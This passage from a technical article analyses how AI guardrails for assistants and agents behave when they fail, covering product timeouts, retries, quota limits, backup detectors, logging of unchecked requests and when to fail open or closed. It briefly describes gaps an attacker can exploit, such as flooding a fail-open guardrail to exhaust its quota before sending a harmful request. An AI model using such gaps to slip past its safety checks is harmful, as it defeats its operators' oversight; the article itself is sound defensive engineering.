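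Agents are more exposed to brief guardrail errors because they need more checks per task, such as 22 for a task with ten tool calls. If each check has an independent 0.1% chance of failing, at least one will fail in 2.2% of these tasks (1 − 0.999²²), and failing closed would interrupt them.

### Timeouts and retries

The timeout determines when a slow guardrail counts as a failed one. The products differ widely:

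| Product | Timeout | Default after a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangWatch, streamed chunks | 50 milliseconds | Open |
| Copilot Studio, tool calls | 1 second | Open |
| Grafana | 5 seconds | Open |
| Prisma AIRS on LiteLLM | 10 seconds | Closed |
| Fiddler | 12 seconds | Open |
| Gray Swan Cygnal on LiteLLM | 30 seconds | Open |

A short timeout can leave more traffic unchecked than outages do. If 1% of checks exceed the timeout and the guardrail fails open, ten times as many requests go unchecked as in the 99.9% example. Copilot Studio's one-second timeout could be too short for a company whose endpoint calls a cloud safety service. In tests by Hu and colleagues, calls to Azure's service took longer than that on average, so many tool calls would run before the verdict arrived.

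A long timeout can slow every call to the model during an outage. If Grafana's service accepts a connection but never replies, each call waits five seconds and then goes ahead unchecked. An operator can avoid the repeated wait with a circuit breaker, which stops calling a service for a while after several failures and applies the failure policy immediately. To choose a sensible timeout, the operator has to measure how long successful checks take under heavy load and set the limit slightly above nearly all of those times.

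Retries help when a single connection fails. LiteLLM can repeat a check up to five times, though by default it doesn't repeat it at all. Each attempt gets the full timeout, so the longest wait is:

timeout × (retries + 1)

With a five-second timeout, the user can wait up to 10 seconds if the system retries once and 30 seconds if it retries five times. If 1% of checks time out at random, one retry reduces the failures to 0.01%. But during an outage, the retry will probably fail too, and the extra calls may slow the service's recovery. LiteLLM doesn't retry when the endpoint refuses the connection or returns an error code, since another attempt rarely helps. The endpoint must also handle receiving the same text twice without side effects, such as counting one violation as two.

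### Running out of quota

A working guardrail can still reject requests because the customer has sent too many. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces an increase in service quota limits* (2025) describes separate limits on calls per second and text units per second. Sending 20 documents of 30,000 characters each, one per call, takes only 20 calls but uses 600 text units of 1,000 characters. An application could therefore exceed the text-unit limit while staying well within the call limit.

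The failure setting matters more when a quota runs out, because users can cause that failure themselves. If the guardrail fails open when the quota runs out, an attacker can flood it with harmless messages and then send a harmful one unchecked. Limiting how many requests each user can make reduces this risk. It also helps to treat an exhausted quota differently from an outage, as Google's platform does when it reports the error in blocking mode.

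### A second detector as backup

An operator can call a second detector when the first fails. If each is available 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, both will be down at once for about 2.6 seconds a month. The operator still has to decide whether to let text through unchecked or suspend the service during that time.

The backup shouldn't run on the same service as the main detector, so Azure AI Content Safety isn't a suitable backup for Foundry's guardrails, which already run on it. TrueFoundry's built-in prompt injection check also runs on Azure, and its content moderation runs on OpenAI's endpoint. If a customer backs up either check with the service it already uses, one outage may disable both the check and its backup.

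A small, fast guard model on the company's own servers, such as GLiGuard, is a better backup. It can be less accurate than the main detector because it runs only briefly. An assistant that receives 100,000 requests a day would receive about 3,000 during a 43-minute outage. A backup that wrongly flags 6% of harmless texts would block about 180 of them, while failing closed would block all 3,000. The backup should cover the same risks as the main detector, and the operator should regularly send it some ordinary traffic to check that it still works.

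### Finding the requests that went unchecked

An operator whose guardrail fails open needs a record of each unchecked request to review it later. A normal response and an empty list of violations don't show that the check ran, since both can also follow a failed check.

LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* defines separate log values for a guardrail that passed the text, a guardrail that failed to respond, and a request for which no guardrail ran. LiteLLM also writes a critical-level log entry, with an identifier for the call, whenever a custom guardrail fails open. But if Fiddler's detection model fails and its endpoint sends the same reply it sends for harmless text, LiteLLM will presumably record a successful check. Fiddler records the failure in its own log, so the operator has to monitor that log too.

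LangWatch's documentation is inconsistent about whether its counter of fail-open events includes streamed chunks. Its warning logs cover streamed chunks, so the logs are a safer basis for an alert.

Some traffic goes unchecked even when the guardrail is working. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise*, the integration doesn't screen conversations with custom agents a company has built outside the app. API7's AI gateway runs no guardrails on its file upload and download routes, even when the guardrail is set to fail closed, and its records don't show that the check was skipped.

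To look for gaps like these, the operator can compare the number of model requests with the number of completed checks and, every few minutes, repeat the test with nonsense words from a blocked-word list. The repeated test also catches an expired key or a failure inside the detector.

### When to fail open and when to fail closed

In the example with 100,000 requests a day, suppose one request in 1,000 breaks the rules. The 3,000 requests during the guardrail's monthly downtime then include about three violations. Failing closed stops those three along with 2,997 harmless requests, so it is worthwhile only if a violation does about 1,000 times as much damage as a failed request. In general, this threshold is (1 − *p*) ÷ *p*, where *p* is the share of requests that break the rules. In the earlier example, blocking flagged texts during normal operation was worthwhile if a violation did more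 than 11 times as much damage. An operator can therefore have good reason to block flagged texts when the guardrail is working but fail open when it is down.

Failing open adds few violations in this example. A detector with 90% recall already misses about 300 of the month's 3,000 violations, and the outage adds about three. The calculation no longer holds if attackers can cause or notice the outage, because they will send their worst requests while the guardrail is down.

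Failing open suits internal tools that summarise tickets or draft text, where a bad answer does little damage and staff need the tool to do their work. Failing closed suits public assistants that attackers target, and agents that can send files or pay invoices, because those actions may be impossible to reverse. It also suits masking personal data before a prompt goes to another company, since the sender can't take the data back. For the same reason, Copilot Studio's default of letting the tool run seems wrong for agents with powerful tools.

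An agent can have different settings for different tasks. During a guardrail outage, it could still look up leave balances but wait for a person's approval before changing a record. Work that nobody is waiting for, such as summarising the day's tickets overnight, can go into a queue until the guardrail is working again.
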